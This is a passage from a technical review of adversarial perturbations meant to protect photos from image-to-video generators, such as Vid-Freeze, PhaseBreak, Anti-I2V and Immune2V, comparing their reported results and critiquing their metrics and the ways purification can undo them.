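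Yu and colleagues also report that a fixed target like Vid-Freeze's is hard to optimise because its gradient vanishes. This may be because, under softmax, a small rise in the score of a very small weight $w$ increases the weight by only about $w$ times that rise. If frame 20 gives the first frame a weight of 0.001, the gradient for raising that weight is close to zero, even though the weight is furthest from its target there.

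This is hard to reconcile with the 96% drop in optical flow that the Samsung team obtained on SVD with exactly such a target. The averaging over frame rates and motion strengths may explain some of the difference, since Vid-Freeze did far worse without it. Yu and colleagues show example clips that MEDUSA froze more completely than earlier attacks did.

Separate work on video quality supports the link between rank and motion. *Temporal State Transport in Video Generation* (2026) treats rank-one collapse of temporal attention as a fault in ordinary generation and presents a mild correction during generation that requires no retraining. The correction has the most effect on clips whose attention has collapsed furthest. A similar correction could weaken freezing as a defense, because an adversary with an open model might use it to make a frozen clip move again without first cleaning the photo.

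### PhaseBreak makes motion erratic

*PhaseBreak* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) tries to make the motion erratic rather than stop it. It argues that suppressing motion everywhere gives little control over small, local movements such as a gesture, so it attacks the order of events.

PhaseBreak takes features from inside the model as it animates the clean photo, and swaps their values between neighbouring moments. If a feature takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 over four moments, the swapped version is 2, 1, 4, 3. The average is unchanged, but the steady rise becomes a drop, a jump and another drop. PhaseBreak then searches for a perturbation that makes the protected photo's features resemble the swapped sequence.

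Four further terms in the loss reward jerky motion directly. The one with the largest weight is the "twitch" term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{twitch}} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{\langle \Delta h_q,\, \Delta h_{q+1}\rangle}{\|\Delta h_q\|\,\|\Delta h_{q+1}\|}\right]$$

where $\Delta h_q$ is the change in the features from moment $q$ to the next. (The full formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero.) The term is 1 when successive changes point the same way, as in 1, 2, 3, 4, and −1 when they point in opposite directions, as in 2, 1, 4, 3. Minimising it makes the features jerk back and forth.

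These extra terms seem to contribute at least as much as the reordering that gives the method its name. Zhang and colleagues measured flow acceleration, which tracks how abruptly the amount of motion changes. On SVD, the full method raised it by 59%, compared with 43% without the main reordering term and 26% without the term that rewards acceleration. On the second model, DynamiCrafter, the term that rewards large changes between moments had the largest effect.

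They used 355 photos and a budget of 16/255. The clips were 14 frames long on SVD and 16 on DynamiCrafter, an open model of about the same age that also takes a prompt. This table gives the change from unprotected photos on their five measures. They count a rise in any of the first four, or a fall in the last, as protection.

| Measure | PhaseBreak on SVD | MEDUSA on SVD | Vid-Freeze on SVD | PhaseBreak on DynamiCrafter | MEDUSA on DynamiCrafter |
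|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow acceleration | +59.1% | −82.9% | +1.4% | +635% | +607% |
| Flow jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | +70.6% | −81.3% | +6.5% | +743% | +670% |
| Direction inconsistency | +461% | +537% | +411% | +48.2% | +45.2% |
| Warping error (mismatch between neighbouring frames) | +31.7% | −57.3% | +5.8% | +146% | +113% |
| Motion smoothness | −0.62% | +1.11% | −0.06% | −3.84% | −2.87% |

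MEDUSA evidently froze SVD's motion, as its developers intended, and therefore scored poorly on four of the five measures. The exception is direction inconsistency, probably because the direction of a barely detectable movement is close to random. On DynamiCrafter, contrary to its purpose, MEDUSA made the motion almost as erratic as PhaseBreak did. Vid-Freeze left SVD's motion nearly unchanged, in sharp contrast to the Samsung team's results. Freezing attacks may therefore be quite sensitive to implementation or to the model's settings.

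PhaseBreak's results are uneven. On SVD, a budget of 4/255 raised flow acceleration by 38.7%, 8/255 by 14.5% and 12/255 by 20.1%, though a larger perturbation should have a larger effect. Perturbations computed on DynamiCrafter raised flow acceleration on SVD by 144%, more than twice as much as those computed on SVD itself. Perturbations computed on SVD raised it on DynamiCrafter by only 28.8%, compared with 635% for those computed on DynamiCrafter. Zhang and colleagues take these transfer results as evidence that the protection generalises in both directions, but they report no measure of spread, and some of the differences may be noise. Both models also process time along a separate axis, so the test provides little evidence about diffusion transformers with full attention, such as CogVideoX and Wan.

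PhaseBreak is hard to see. It perturbs only the person or object in the photo, which gives an LPIPS of 0.068 for SVD and 0.051 for DynamiCrafter. Averaging over the unchanged background makes these scores look better, though, and the changes are all in the part of the photo that people look at most.

### Attacking the motion instructions

Some image-to-video (I2V) models accept a drawn path as well as a photo. The user marks an object and supplies a box showing where it should be in each frame. *CtrlAttack* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacks this path and leaves the photo unchanged. This is a very different problem from protecting a photo, because the photo's owner does not control the path that an adversary draws.

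The black-box version adds a small velocity to the boxes, so an extra pixel per frame puts a box 20 pixels off course after 20 frames. The attacker tries random variations of a smooth drift, generates a clip for each, tracks the object, and moves towards the variations that send the object furthest from its original path. The white-box version works inside the model and shifts the positions from which the model reads features within each box.

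Xu and colleagues tested four models on 100 videos. They report success rates of 90% to 94% in white-box tests and 81% to 89% in black-box tests, with little change in picture quality. But they count any increase, however small, in the distance from the original path as a success. The average distance rose by 19% to 32% in the white-box tests and by 9% to 13% in the black-box tests.

The black-box test also has a problem, because it gives the model altered boxes and then measures how far the object strays from the original ones. Even a model that followed the altered boxes perfectly would count as successfully attacked. The white-box results are better evidence of a weakness in the models, though few attackers would have white-box access to someone else's generator.

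### Does a frozen clip protect anyone?

Chowdhury and colleagues think freezing is stronger protection than distortion. A good argument for this is that the harm in a fake video usually comes from invented actions, and a frozen clip contains none. It shows the person as they appeared in a photo they had already chosen to post. A fraudster could add a cloned voice to the still face, but could do the same with the original photo, without a video model.

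In *I2V-DETACH*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) disagree because they think protection should reduce how well the video preserves the photo's identity and content. They name Vid-Freeze among the methods whose videos can still preserve both. Li and colleagues similarly want videos that no longer reproduce the photo faithfully. *Anti-Prompt* (2026) lists low-motion scenes among its limitations because the clip may stay close to the photo and the protection is harder to see.

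The choice of score can decide the argument before anyone runs a test. One of the scores that Lee and colleagues use, I2V Subject, combines the similarity between the photo and the generated frames with the similarity between neighbouring frames:

$$\text{IS} = 0.4\,\max_t c_t + 0.3\,\operatorname{mean}_t r_t + 0.3\,\min_t r_t$$

where $c_t$ compares frame $t$ with the photo and $r_t$ compares it with the frame before. In a perfectly frozen copy of the photo, every similarity is 1, so the score is 100 on their scale. Clips from unprotected photos scored 97.3 on CogVideoX, and Lee and colleagues count lower scores as better protection. By this measure, a perfect freeze is worse than no protection at all. By average optical flow, it is the best result possible.

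Other scores have similar problems. Vid-Freeze raised subject consistency on SVD from 0.980 to 0.990, which would count as a failure in I2VGuard's tests. In the first version of the Vid-Freeze paper, the similarity between the video and its prompt did not fall, even though the clips no longer carried out the requested action. Such a score probably depends mostly on what is in the picture, so a motionless dog would match much of the prompt "a dog running towards the camera".

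Human ratings can't settle the matter, because they depend on what people are asked. The Samsung team asked people how good the protection was, and frozen clips got nearly full marks. Lee and colleagues asked, among other things, how faithfully a clip preserved the photo's content. A frozen clip would score badly on that question, but they didn't test Vid-Freeze.

A complete freeze should protect someone who fears a fabricated video. A near-freeze may not, and average optical flow doesn't distinguish the two well. Vid-Freeze's average on CogVideoX is 0.05. If flow is measured in pixels per frame, as is usual, a mouth that fills 1% of the picture and moves five pixels per frame would produce that average on its own, so an otherwise still portrait could appear to talk.

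Freezing also leaves the face intact, so if compression or a different model restores the motion, the adversary has a convincing video. PhaseBreak has a related weakness, because a twitching clip may still show the person doing what the prompt described. Zhang and colleagues report neither human ratings nor identity scores. A fairer test would measure likeness as well as motion around the face and body, and count a clip as harmless if the person does nothing new or is no longer recognisable.

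## Anti-I2V and still-image methods run against video models

Papers on image-to-video (I2V) protection often argue that attacks designed for still-image models have too little effect on video models. Vu and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research make this argument in their CVPR 2026 paper on Anti-I2V, their method for protecting photos of people. They call the older attacks insufficient because those attacks aren't designed to disrupt the later frames. But their own tests of several older attacks on three video models only partly support the argument.

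### Which attacks they compared

The three models were CogVideoX, DynamiCrafter and Open-Sora 1.2. CogVideoX and Open-Sora are diffusion transformers (DiTs), while DynamiCrafter is an older U-Net.

Vu and colleagues took three methods from still-image work: AdvDM, which raises the denoising loss; Mist, which adds an attack on the encoder of the variational autoencoder (VAE); and a method by Xue, Liang and colleagues based on score distillation. Normally, the gradient of the denoising loss passes back through the denoising network and then through the VAE encoder. Score distillation skips the pass through the network and uses the network's prediction error as the gradient at the latent, which saves time and memory. The method has two versions, SDS+, which raises the loss, and SDS−, which lowers it.

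VGMShield, from 2024, was the only competing method designed for video. Vu and colleagues left out DORMANT because it needs a sequence of poses, Vid-Freeze because it needs a larger graphics card than their 40 GB one, and I2VGuard because its code isn't public. These reasons are understandable, but they mean that Anti-I2V outperformed only a fairly weak set of competitors. Missing code also needn't prevent a comparison, since Lee and colleagues later wrote their own version of I2VGuard using details from its developers. They had to do the same for Anti-I2V because company policy prevented its developers from releasing the code.

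Every method had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. Vu and colleagues computed the older losses on the video models themselves in their transfer tests, and appear to have done the same in this comparison. The comparison therefore tests the losses, and gives little evidence of how well Mist would work against video models if someone downloaded it and ran it on Stable Diffusion.

Vu and colleagues generated 5,000 clips from 1,000 portraits and 1,000 clips from 200 pictures of people in action. They based the portraits on CelebV-Text, a collection of face videos, but report in their supplement that they generated them from written descriptions with the image model FLUX. They took the action pictures from UCF101.

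### How much the older attacks achieved

This table gives identity similarity (ISM), where lower scores mean stronger protection.

| Method | CogVideoX, portraits | DynamiCrafter, portraits | Open-Sora, portraits | CogVideoX, action | DynamiCrafter, action | Open-Sora, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.721 | 0.528 | 0.598 | 0.466 | 0.384 | 0.400 |
| AdvDM | 0.583 | 0.269 | 0.506 | 0.370 | 0.110 | 0.346 |
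| SDS+ | 0.591 | 0.264 | 0.502 | 0.381 | 0.122 | 0.355 |
| SDS− | 0.607 | 0.278 | 0.508 | 0.386 | 0.128 | 0.333 |
| Mist | 0.561 | 0.262 | 0.493 | 0.355 | 0.100 | 0.339 |
| VGMShield | 0.554 | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.361 | 0.108 | 0.341 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.448 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.346 | 0.068 | 0.318 |

Anti-I2V has the lowest score in every column, but the older attacks also lower the scores. On CogVideoX, Mist achieved 59% of Anti-I2V's drop for portraits and more than 90% for action clips. VGMShield, though designed for video, did about as well as Mist.

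The choice of video model made more difference than the choice between Mist and Anti-I2V. Mist, an attack from still-image work, cut ISM on portraits by 50% on DynamiCrafter, a U-Net, but by only 22% on CogVideoX and 18% on Open-Sora, both DiTs. The newer Anti-I2V cut it by 38% on CogVideoX and 23% on Open-Sora, both smaller reductions than Mist's on DynamiCrafter.

The narrow ISM gap on action clips (0.346 against 0.355 on CogVideoX) may be partly due to the measure itself. Faces in these clips are often small or turned away, and even unprotected clips scored only 0.466, about the same as portraits that Anti-I2V had protected, so ISM has less room to fall. But the other scores were close too. DINO similarity, which uses a general vision network to compare the frames with the clean photo, was 0.734 for Anti-I2V and 0.751 for Mist.

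The results for picture quality were similar. Vu and colleagues measured it with Q-Align, a model that rates pictures and videos. On CogVideoX portraits, the video score fell from 0.802 to 0.543 with AdvDM and to 0.532 with Anti-I2V. On Open-Sora, SDS+ lowered the score to 0.548, slightly further than Anti-I2V, which lowered it to 0.554. Anti-I2V had a clear lead only on DynamiCrafter, where it lowered the score to 0.047, compared with 0.207 for the best older attack.

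### How Anti-I2V works

Anti-I2V first has a vision-language model write a detailed description of the person in the photo, and the video model generates a reference clip from that description. The method then adds noise to the clip's latent and has the network denoise it, using the perturbed photo as the source photo. To save memory, it uses only the clip's first four frames.

Anti-I2V first converts the photo from red, green and blue (RGB) into L\*a\*b\*, where L\* is lightness, a\* runs from green to red and b\* from blue to yellow. It perturbs only a\* and b\*, so a cheek may become slightly greener but no lighter or darker. People notice such changes less than changes in brightness.

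After converting back to RGB, Anti-I2V applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves represent broad changes, such as one side of the photo being brighter than the other, while high-frequency waves carry fine texture. The method changes the lowest 25% of frequencies because compression and blurring mostly remove fine detail. As published, the algorithm also discards the photo's own higher frequencies, which would soften it slightly. Finally, it limits every RGB value to within 16 levels of the original.

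Two new losses guide these changes. The first, *internal representation collapse*, makes late layers of the denoising network resemble an early one. Vu and colleagues visualised the features in each block and found that recognisable content appeared after block 27 in CogVideoX and block 19 in Open-Sora, while block 3 contained almost none. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}} = \mathbb{E}\left\|h_j(x') - h_3(x')\right\|_2^2$$

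where $x'$ is the protected photo, $h_3$ the normalised features from block 3, and $h_j$ those from a late block. Anti-I2V applies it to the last three blocks. If the loss reached zero, those blocks would pass on no more about the face than block 3 does.

The second, *internal representation anchor*, pulls features towards those of an unrelated picture $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}\left\|h_m(x') - h_m(y)\right\|_2^2 + \left\|E_n(x') - E_n(y)\right\|_2^2$$

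Here $h_m$ denotes the features at layer $m$ of the denoising network, and $E_n$ denotes the features at layer $n$ of the VAE's encoder. PhotoGuard and Mist also pull a photo's encoding towards a target, but they use only the encoder's final output.

Anti-I2V minimises the sum of these losses minus the denoising loss, so it also raises the denoising loss, as AdvDM does. It adds two small terms based on CLIP and LPIPS. The signs of these terms are presumably misprinted, because as printed they would keep the CLIP features close to the original and make the perturbation more visible.

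None of these terms compares one frame with another, so any damage to consistency over time has to come indirectly, from degraded features that spread through the network. The computation also uses only four frames, compared with CogVideoX's 49.

### Where the improvement comes from

Vu and colleagues added the losses one at a time on 200 portraits, using CogVideoX and the new kind of perturbation. The denoising loss alone gave an ISM of 0.582. Adding the collapse loss to it gave 0.535, while adding the anchor loss gave 0.507 in the VAE and 0.493 in the denoising network. With both parts of the anchor loss, the score was 0.484, and the collapse loss lowered it only to 0.476. Adding the CLIP and LPIPS terms then lowered it to 0.462.

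Most of the gain therefore comes from the anchor loss, which pulls features towards another picture. Still-image attacks already used this idea, and Anti-I2V's advance is to apply it throughout a video model. The collapse loss is more original but adds little to the anchor loss.

Changing colour and low frequencies doesn't help much by itself either. With only the denoising loss, perturbing a\* and b\* gave an ISM of 0.672, and perturbing frequencies gave 0.633. Combining them gave 0.582, the same as an ordinary RGB perturbation, but lowered video quality more, to 0.610 on Q-Align compared with 0.692 for RGB.

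With the full set of losses, however, the RGB version scored 0.55 and the combination 0.46. The new losses improved the RGB version by only about 0.03 but the combination by 0.12. The reason isn't clear, though the optimiser may be part of it. Anti-I2V uses AdamW, which adapts the size of each step, while the older methods used projected gradient descent (PGD) with fixed steps of 1/255. Giving Mist the same optimiser would have made the main comparison fairer.

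Anti-I2V led even though its perturbation changed the photos less, scoring 0.200 on LPIPS compared with 0.205 for AdvDM and 0.271 for Mist. It also worked with three new prompts for each photo, lowering ISM on CogVideoX from 0.646 to 0.407.

### Are still-image attacks insufficient for video?

An outside test by Lee and colleagues is less favourable to Anti-I2V. They adapted two still-image attacks, EditShield and AdvPaint, to three video models and compared them with Anti-I2V on 100 pictures, 80 of them related to people, with a budget of 8/255. This table gives DINO similarity on a scale of 100, where lower scores again mean stronger protection.

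| Method | CogVideoX | LTX-Video | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 89.2 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| EditShield | 86.1 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| AdvPaint | 78.4 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| Anti-I2V | 82.3 | 75.1 | 77.3 |

AdvPaint beat Anti-I2V on all three models, and EditShield beat Anti-I2V on two. Twenty people also rated how faithfully the clips preserved the photo, from 1 to 5. On CogVideoX, they gave 4.33 to clips from photos protected with Anti-I2V and 3.33 to clips from photos protected with AdvPaint.

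There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival to Anti-I2V, gave it half its usual perturbation budget, and apparently ran it for 50 steps instead of 200. Their version may also differ from the original. Under their budget, no colour value can change by more than 8 levels, so the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) can't fall below about 30.1 dB. Yet they measured 28.7 dB for Anti-I2V on CogVideoX and 25.1 dB on Open-Sora. Either their version exceeded the budget or the measurement included some other change to the photos. Exceeding the budget should have helped Anti-I2V, but AdvPaint still did better.

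Another gap in the Qualcomm comparison is random noise, without which it is hard to tell how much of an attack's effect comes from the computed pattern. Guo, Qu and Lu (2026), in *I2VShield*, included it when they tested PhotoGuard on 100 pictures. They measured subject consistency rather than likeness:

| Method | CogVideoX | Wan 2.1 | Open-Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.924 |
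| Random noise | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.924 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.902 | 0.838 | 0.927 |
| I2VShield | 0.896 | 0.829 | 0.921 |

PhotoGuard had little effect on CogVideoX and no useful effect on Open-Sora 2, but a clear effect on Wan 2.1. I2VShield, a trained network that produces a perturbation from a photo and an expected prompt in one pass, was only slightly stronger. Its main advantage is lower memory use. On Wan 2.1 it needed about 12 GB of graphics memory per photo, compared with 41 GB for PhotoGuard.

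Still-image attacks achieve much of what the specialised methods do, and sometimes more, when their losses are computed on the video model. The claim that they are insufficient for video is therefore too strong if it means that they barely work. On DiTs, the generated videos still look a good deal like the person in the photo, but this is also true with Anti-I2V. An ISM of 0.448 is an average, and Vu and colleagues don't report how many clips a face-recognition system would still match to the photo.

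### Transfer to other models

The evidence that Anti-I2V is an improvement is stronger when the adversary uses a different model. Vu and colleagues computed perturbations on CogVideoX and tested them on three other models, including a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. The table again shows ISM.

| Method | Open-Sora | DynamiCrafter | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.608 | 0.337 | 0.544 |
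| SDS+ | 0.606 | 0.309 | 0.538 |
| SDS− | 0.568 | 0.286 | 0.608 |
| Mist | 0.547 | 0.289 | 0.635 |
| VGMShield | 0.566 | 0.322 | 0.628 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.467 | 0.294 | 0.439 |

Unprotected photos had an ISM of 0.672 on Wan 2.2, so Anti-I2V lowered it by 0.233 and the best older attack lowered it by 0.134. On Open-Sora, AdvDM and SDS+ seem to have had no effect on likeness, since unprotected portraits scored 0.598 in the main test. Anti-I2V did almost as well as when Vu and colleagues computed it directly on Open-Sora.

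The advantage disappeared on DynamiCrafter, where SDS− and Mist had slightly lower scores. Oddly, Mist was the best of the older attacks on Open-Sora but the worst on Wan 2.2. The table includes no measure of spread, so small differences between scores are weak evidence.

Lee and colleagues also tested 30 photos on a commercial model, Luma Ray 3.2. DINO similarity fell from 83.6 without protection to 81.5 with Anti-I2V and 79.9 with EditShield. A two-point drop on so few photos is weak evidence that Anti-I2V would protect anyone from a commercial service.

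### When purification lowers identity similarity

Vu and colleagues found that applying DiffPure, a purification method, to photos protected with Anti-I2V lowered ISM from 0.46 to 0.33. This result is odd because, taken at face value, it means that trying to remove the protection made it stronger.

A more likely explanation is that DiffPure changed the face. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) explains that DiffPure adds random noise to a photo and has a diffusion model remove it. The noise hides the perturbation, but it also hides details of the eyes, nose and mouth, which the diffusion model replaces with plausible guesses. The video model then animates a slightly different person, which lowers ISM just as a working perturbation would.

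The RGB version of the perturbation supports the same conclusion. It scored 0.55 before DiffPure, compared with 0.46 for the combined version, but both scored 0.33 afterward. This would be expected if DiffPure had erased the difference between them and alone determined the final score.

Running DiffPure on unprotected photos would show how much of the remaining loss of likeness comes from the perturbation and how much from DiffPure itself, but Vu and colleagues report no such control. If those photos also scored 0.33, the perturbation would account for none of the remaining loss, and if they scored 0.50, it would account for 0.17. The quality scores also stayed low after DiffPure, at 0.55 to 0.59 compared with 0.80 for unprotected portraits in the main test, but DiffPure itself might have reduced the quality.

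Research on still-image models shows that purification can change a face, though it doesn't always lower the face similarity score. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that LatentDiffPure, a method related to DiffPure that works on latents, changed identity significantly. In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026), which tested a still-image model customised to a person, DiffPure raised face similarity from 0.220 to 0.375, compared with 0.498 for clean photos. A model that learns from several cleaned photos may average out the errors in each, while an I2V model has only one photo to work from.

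An adversary can also use GrIDPure, which Zhao and colleagues designed to preserve more of the picture by cleaning it in sections, with many small steps. On photos protected with Anti-I2V, it raised ISM from 0.46 to 0.49 and video quality from 0.56 to 0.68. The improvement is modest, but the resulting video shows the right person, whereas using DiffPure produces a video of someone else.

JPEG compression hardly affected Anti-I2V, raising ISM only to 0.47. But Vu and colleagues tested each kind of processing separately, and a photo posted online often goes through several. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) compressed protected portraits at 75% quality and then halved their width and height. They ran these images through Hallo, a model that animates a portrait to match recorded speech, and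 compared the clips with those from clean portraits.

The processing brought the clips closer to the clean ones, raising SSIM from 0.53 to 0.65 for Mist, from 0.54 to 0.65 for PhotoGuard, and from 0.54 to 0.71 for a variant of AdvDM. Shrinking a portrait changes the clip even without a perturbation, so these figures probably understate how much protection the processing removed. Sun and colleagues didn't test Anti-I2V, whose low-frequency changes might survive the processing better.

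## Immune2V and Anti-Prompt: fading perturbations and the text prompt

Anti-I2V computes its perturbation on the first four frames of a clip and relies on the damage spreading to the rest, but with recent image-to-video (I2V) models it often doesn't. Long and colleagues, who published a method called Immune2V in April 2026, give two reasons why a perturbation that ruins an edit of a still image can leave a video almost intact. The encoded perturbation fades over the length of the clip, and a text prompt that fits the photo steers generation back towards a normal video.

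Anti-Prompt also targets the prompt's influence, but its developers, at POSTECH in South Korea, started from a different observation, that I2V models animate even clean photos badly without a prompt. The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) accepted the work for its 2026 meeting, according to POSTECH CVLab's *8 papers have been accepted to ECCV 2026* (2026).

### How the perturbation fades

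Long and colleagues used 17-frame clips, so Wan's 3D causal VAE encoded the photo and 16 blank frames into five time slices. Only the first slice covers the photo. The photo can affect the other four only through what the encoder carries over from earlier frames.

They ran an adapted version of PhotoGuard's encoder attack, with a target picture followed by black frames, and measured two quantities for each slice $t$:

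$$d_t = \left\|z_t^{\text{target}} - z_t\right\|_2, \qquad g_t = \left\|\nabla_I\, d_t\right\|_2$$

where $I$ is the photo, $z_t$ its latent in that slice, and $z_t^{\text{target}}$ the target's. The distance $d_t$ fell steadily from slice to slice. The gradient $g_t$, which measures how strongly a change to the photo would affect that distance, became negligible in the later slices.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the sum of these gradients, so it optimizes almost entirely for the first slice. If the gradients for the five slices had sizes 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the first slice would contribute about 70% of the total and the last less than 1%.

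The gradients are better evidence of fading than the distances are. As printed, the formula for $d_t$ uses the latent of the clean photo, so the distance depends on the chosen target and not on the perturbation. If blank frames follow both the photo and the target, the later slices of their latents will be similar whatever the attack does.

Fading also doesn't fully explain why the video recovers. The later slices hold little of the photo even when the photo is clean, so they don't give the network an undamaged copy. The network has to get the missing content from somewhere else, perhaps from what survives in the first slice, from the CLIP features or from the prompt.

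### How the prompt corrects the video

In each block, Wan's denoising network adds the information that the video tokens take from the prompt to the information they take from the photo's CLIP features. Both push generation in the same direction when the prompt fits the photo, but a mismatched prompt creates a conflict that builds up from block to block. When Long and colleagues gave the model a photo of a swan and a prompt about a dragon, the clip didn't clearly resemble either.

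To measure the prompt's influence, they compared two generations. The reference run used the clean photo and a matching prompt, and the other run changed either the photo or the prompt. At each denoising step, they decoded both runs' current estimates of the finished result and measured the distance between them using DINO features. They then fitted a line to the distances across the steps. A positive slope means the runs drifted apart, and a negative slope means the second run moved back towards the reference.

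| Second run | Slope |
|---|---|
| Clean photo, unrelated prompt | +0.00386 |
| Photo with encoder attack, fitting prompt | −0.01002 |
| Photo with Immune2V, fitting prompt | −0.00688 |

If the slope is per step, the run with the encoder attack moved about 0.25 closer to the reference over the 25 steps, and the run with Immune2V moved about 0.17 closer, on a scale where unrelated features are about 1 apart. Immune2V therefore slows the return by roughly a third but doesn't stop it.

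The run from the damaged photo recovers, but the experiment doesn't show that the prompt is the cause. The CLIP features may still describe the original photo, and a diffusion model tends to produce natural-looking pictures because it is trained to. Generating from the damaged photo with an empty prompt would have separated the prompt's effect from these other two possible causes, but Long and colleagues don't report such a run.

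Even if the prompt is responsible for the recovery, it can restore only what it describes. "A man speaks at a desk" may bring back a convincing man at a desk, but his likeness has to come from the photo. DINO distances don't reliably show whether a recovered clip has the right face, so a test of identity similarity (ISM) would have been useful.

### Immune2V's two losses

To counter fading, Immune2V changes the target. It repeats the target picture in every frame, so that every slice of the target has content, and minimises

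$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T'} \left\|z_t^{\text{adv}} - z_t^{\text{target}}\right\|_2$$

where $z_t^{\text{adv}}$ is the protected photo's latent in slice $t$ and $T'$ the number of slices. Blank frames still follow the protected photo, so its later slices probably never get close to the target. But the mismatch gives PGD a reason to change them.

To counter the prompt, Immune2V tries to make the photo affect the network as a wrong prompt would. It first generates a clip from the clean photo with an unrelated prompt, such as "A massive firework explodes in the sky", and saves the partly denoised latent at every step. During PGD it picks one of these latents at random and passes it through the first three blocks of the network twice. One pass uses the clean photo and the firework prompt. The other uses the protected photo and a fitting prompt, such as "A black swan swimming in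 the river". The loss is the difference between the resulting features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sem}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \left\|h_{\tau,t}^{\text{bad}} - h_{\tau,t}^{\text{adv}}\right\|_2\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the step, $h^{\text{bad}}$ the features from the pass with the firework prompt and $h^{\text{adv}}$ those from the pass with the protected photo. If the loss reached zero, the swan prompt with the protected photo would have the same effect on those blocks as the firework prompt with the clean one. Immune2V uses only the first 10 of the 25 steps, when the layout of the video takes shape.

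The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ST}} + 0.125\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sem}}$. Long and colleagues ran 500 PGD steps per photo, which took about 25 minutes on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

Someone who protects a photo this way has to guess a fitting prompt in advance, and an adversary will write a different one. Long and colleagues report no test with other prompts. They also recommend generating the test clips with the same guidance scale they used when computing the perturbation. This setting controls how closely the model follows the prompt, and an adversary can choose any value.

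### What Immune2V achieved

The Immune2V tests used 50 photos, mostly first frames from DAVIS, a collection of videos with clearly visible moving objects. The video model was the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. In this table, lower scores mean stronger protection.

| Photo | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Aesthetic score | Similarity to the photo | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
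| Original | 95.88 | 96.26 | 5.24 | 84.97 | 30.55 |
| Random noise | 95.49 | 96.58 | 5.27 | 81.15 | 30.28 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 93.63 | 95.44 | 4.78 | 73.36 | 29.92 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 95.12 | 96.50 | 5.07 | 84.23 | 30.25 |
| Immune2V | 91.71 | 93.42 | 4.35 | 73.58 | 29.84 |

Immune2V lowered subject consistency by 4.2 points. A simple adaptation of PhotoGuard's encoder attack, a method from 2023, lowered it by 2.3, more than half as much. Immune2V's lead on motion smoothness is more convincing, at 2.8 points against 0.8. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack did badly, but Long and colleagues had to compute it on a single frame with 10 denoising steps to fit it into memory. This effectively made it a still-image attack, so its result doesn't show what it could do on a whole clip.

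Testing each loss alone supports the fading explanation better than the prompt explanation. With only the filled target, subject consistency fell to 92.12, about 90% of the full method's drop. With only the loss that imitates a wrong prompt, it was 93.68, no better than PhotoGuard. This second loss contributed more to the aesthetic score, which was 4.87 with the filled target alone, no better than PhotoGuard, and 4.36 with both losses.

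All of these results are for a budget of 32/255, twice what most I2V papers allow. At 16/255, subject consistency still looks respectable at 92.62, but the frames' similarity to the photo was 83.63, only 1.3 points below the score for unprotected photos. At 32/255, the gap was 11.4 points. Long and colleagues call 8/255 and 16/255 insufficient. They ran the competing methods only at 32/255, so their results don't show whether Immune2V would keep its lead at the usual budget. In later tests on Wan 2.1 at 16/255, Li, Xing and colleagues found that existing protections tended to cause only local flaws and left the subject somewhat recognisable.

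The clips were also short, at about one second and five time slices, compared with 21 slices for an ordinary Wan clip. This is probably the most serious gap in the evidence, because the method is designed to stop damage from fading over time, and fading should get worse as clips get longer.

Long and colleagues found two older models, DynamiCrafter and I2VGen-XL, much easier to disrupt than Wan 2.1, but for these two they show example clips without scores. They report no test of transfer between models.

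### A judge and a puzzling column

Long and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that accepts video, compare pairs of clips generated from 30 of the photos and pick the worse one. This table gives the percentage of comparisons in which it picked the Immune2V clip as worse than each alternative.

| Compared with | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency | Match with the prompt | First frame |
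|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 80.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 90.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 26.7 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 70.0 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 60.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 13.3 |

Against PhotoGuard's encoder attack, Immune2V's 53.3% for the prompt and 56.7% for subject consistency represent 16 and 17 photos out of 30. A fair coin would give 17 or more heads in 30 tosses about 29% of the time, so these two results don't show that Immune2V is stronger. The 70% for motion is stronger evidence, since a coin would do that well only about 2% of the time. Immune2V therefore seems to improve on the older attack mainly by disrupting motion.

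The first-frame column is hard to reconcile with the text, which says each figure is the percentage of cases in which Gemini found Immune2V's frame more distorted. If so, Gemini never found Immune2V's first frame more distorted than the one from the original photo, despite a perturbation of up to 32 levels, but found it more distorted than PhotoGuard's in 73.3% of cases. Yet the text also describes PhotoGuard's first frames as severely distorted and Immune2V's as largely intact.

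The column makes sense if it gives the percentage of cases in which Immune2V's frame looked *better*. Immune2V would then beat PhotoGuard's encoder attack 73.3% of the time, as the text claims. But Gemini would also have found Immune2V's first frame more distorted than the original's in all 30 cases. Since the first frame is roughly a copy of the source photo, this would cast doubt on whether the perturbation is imperceptible, as it is supposed to be.

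### How Anti-Prompt weakens the text

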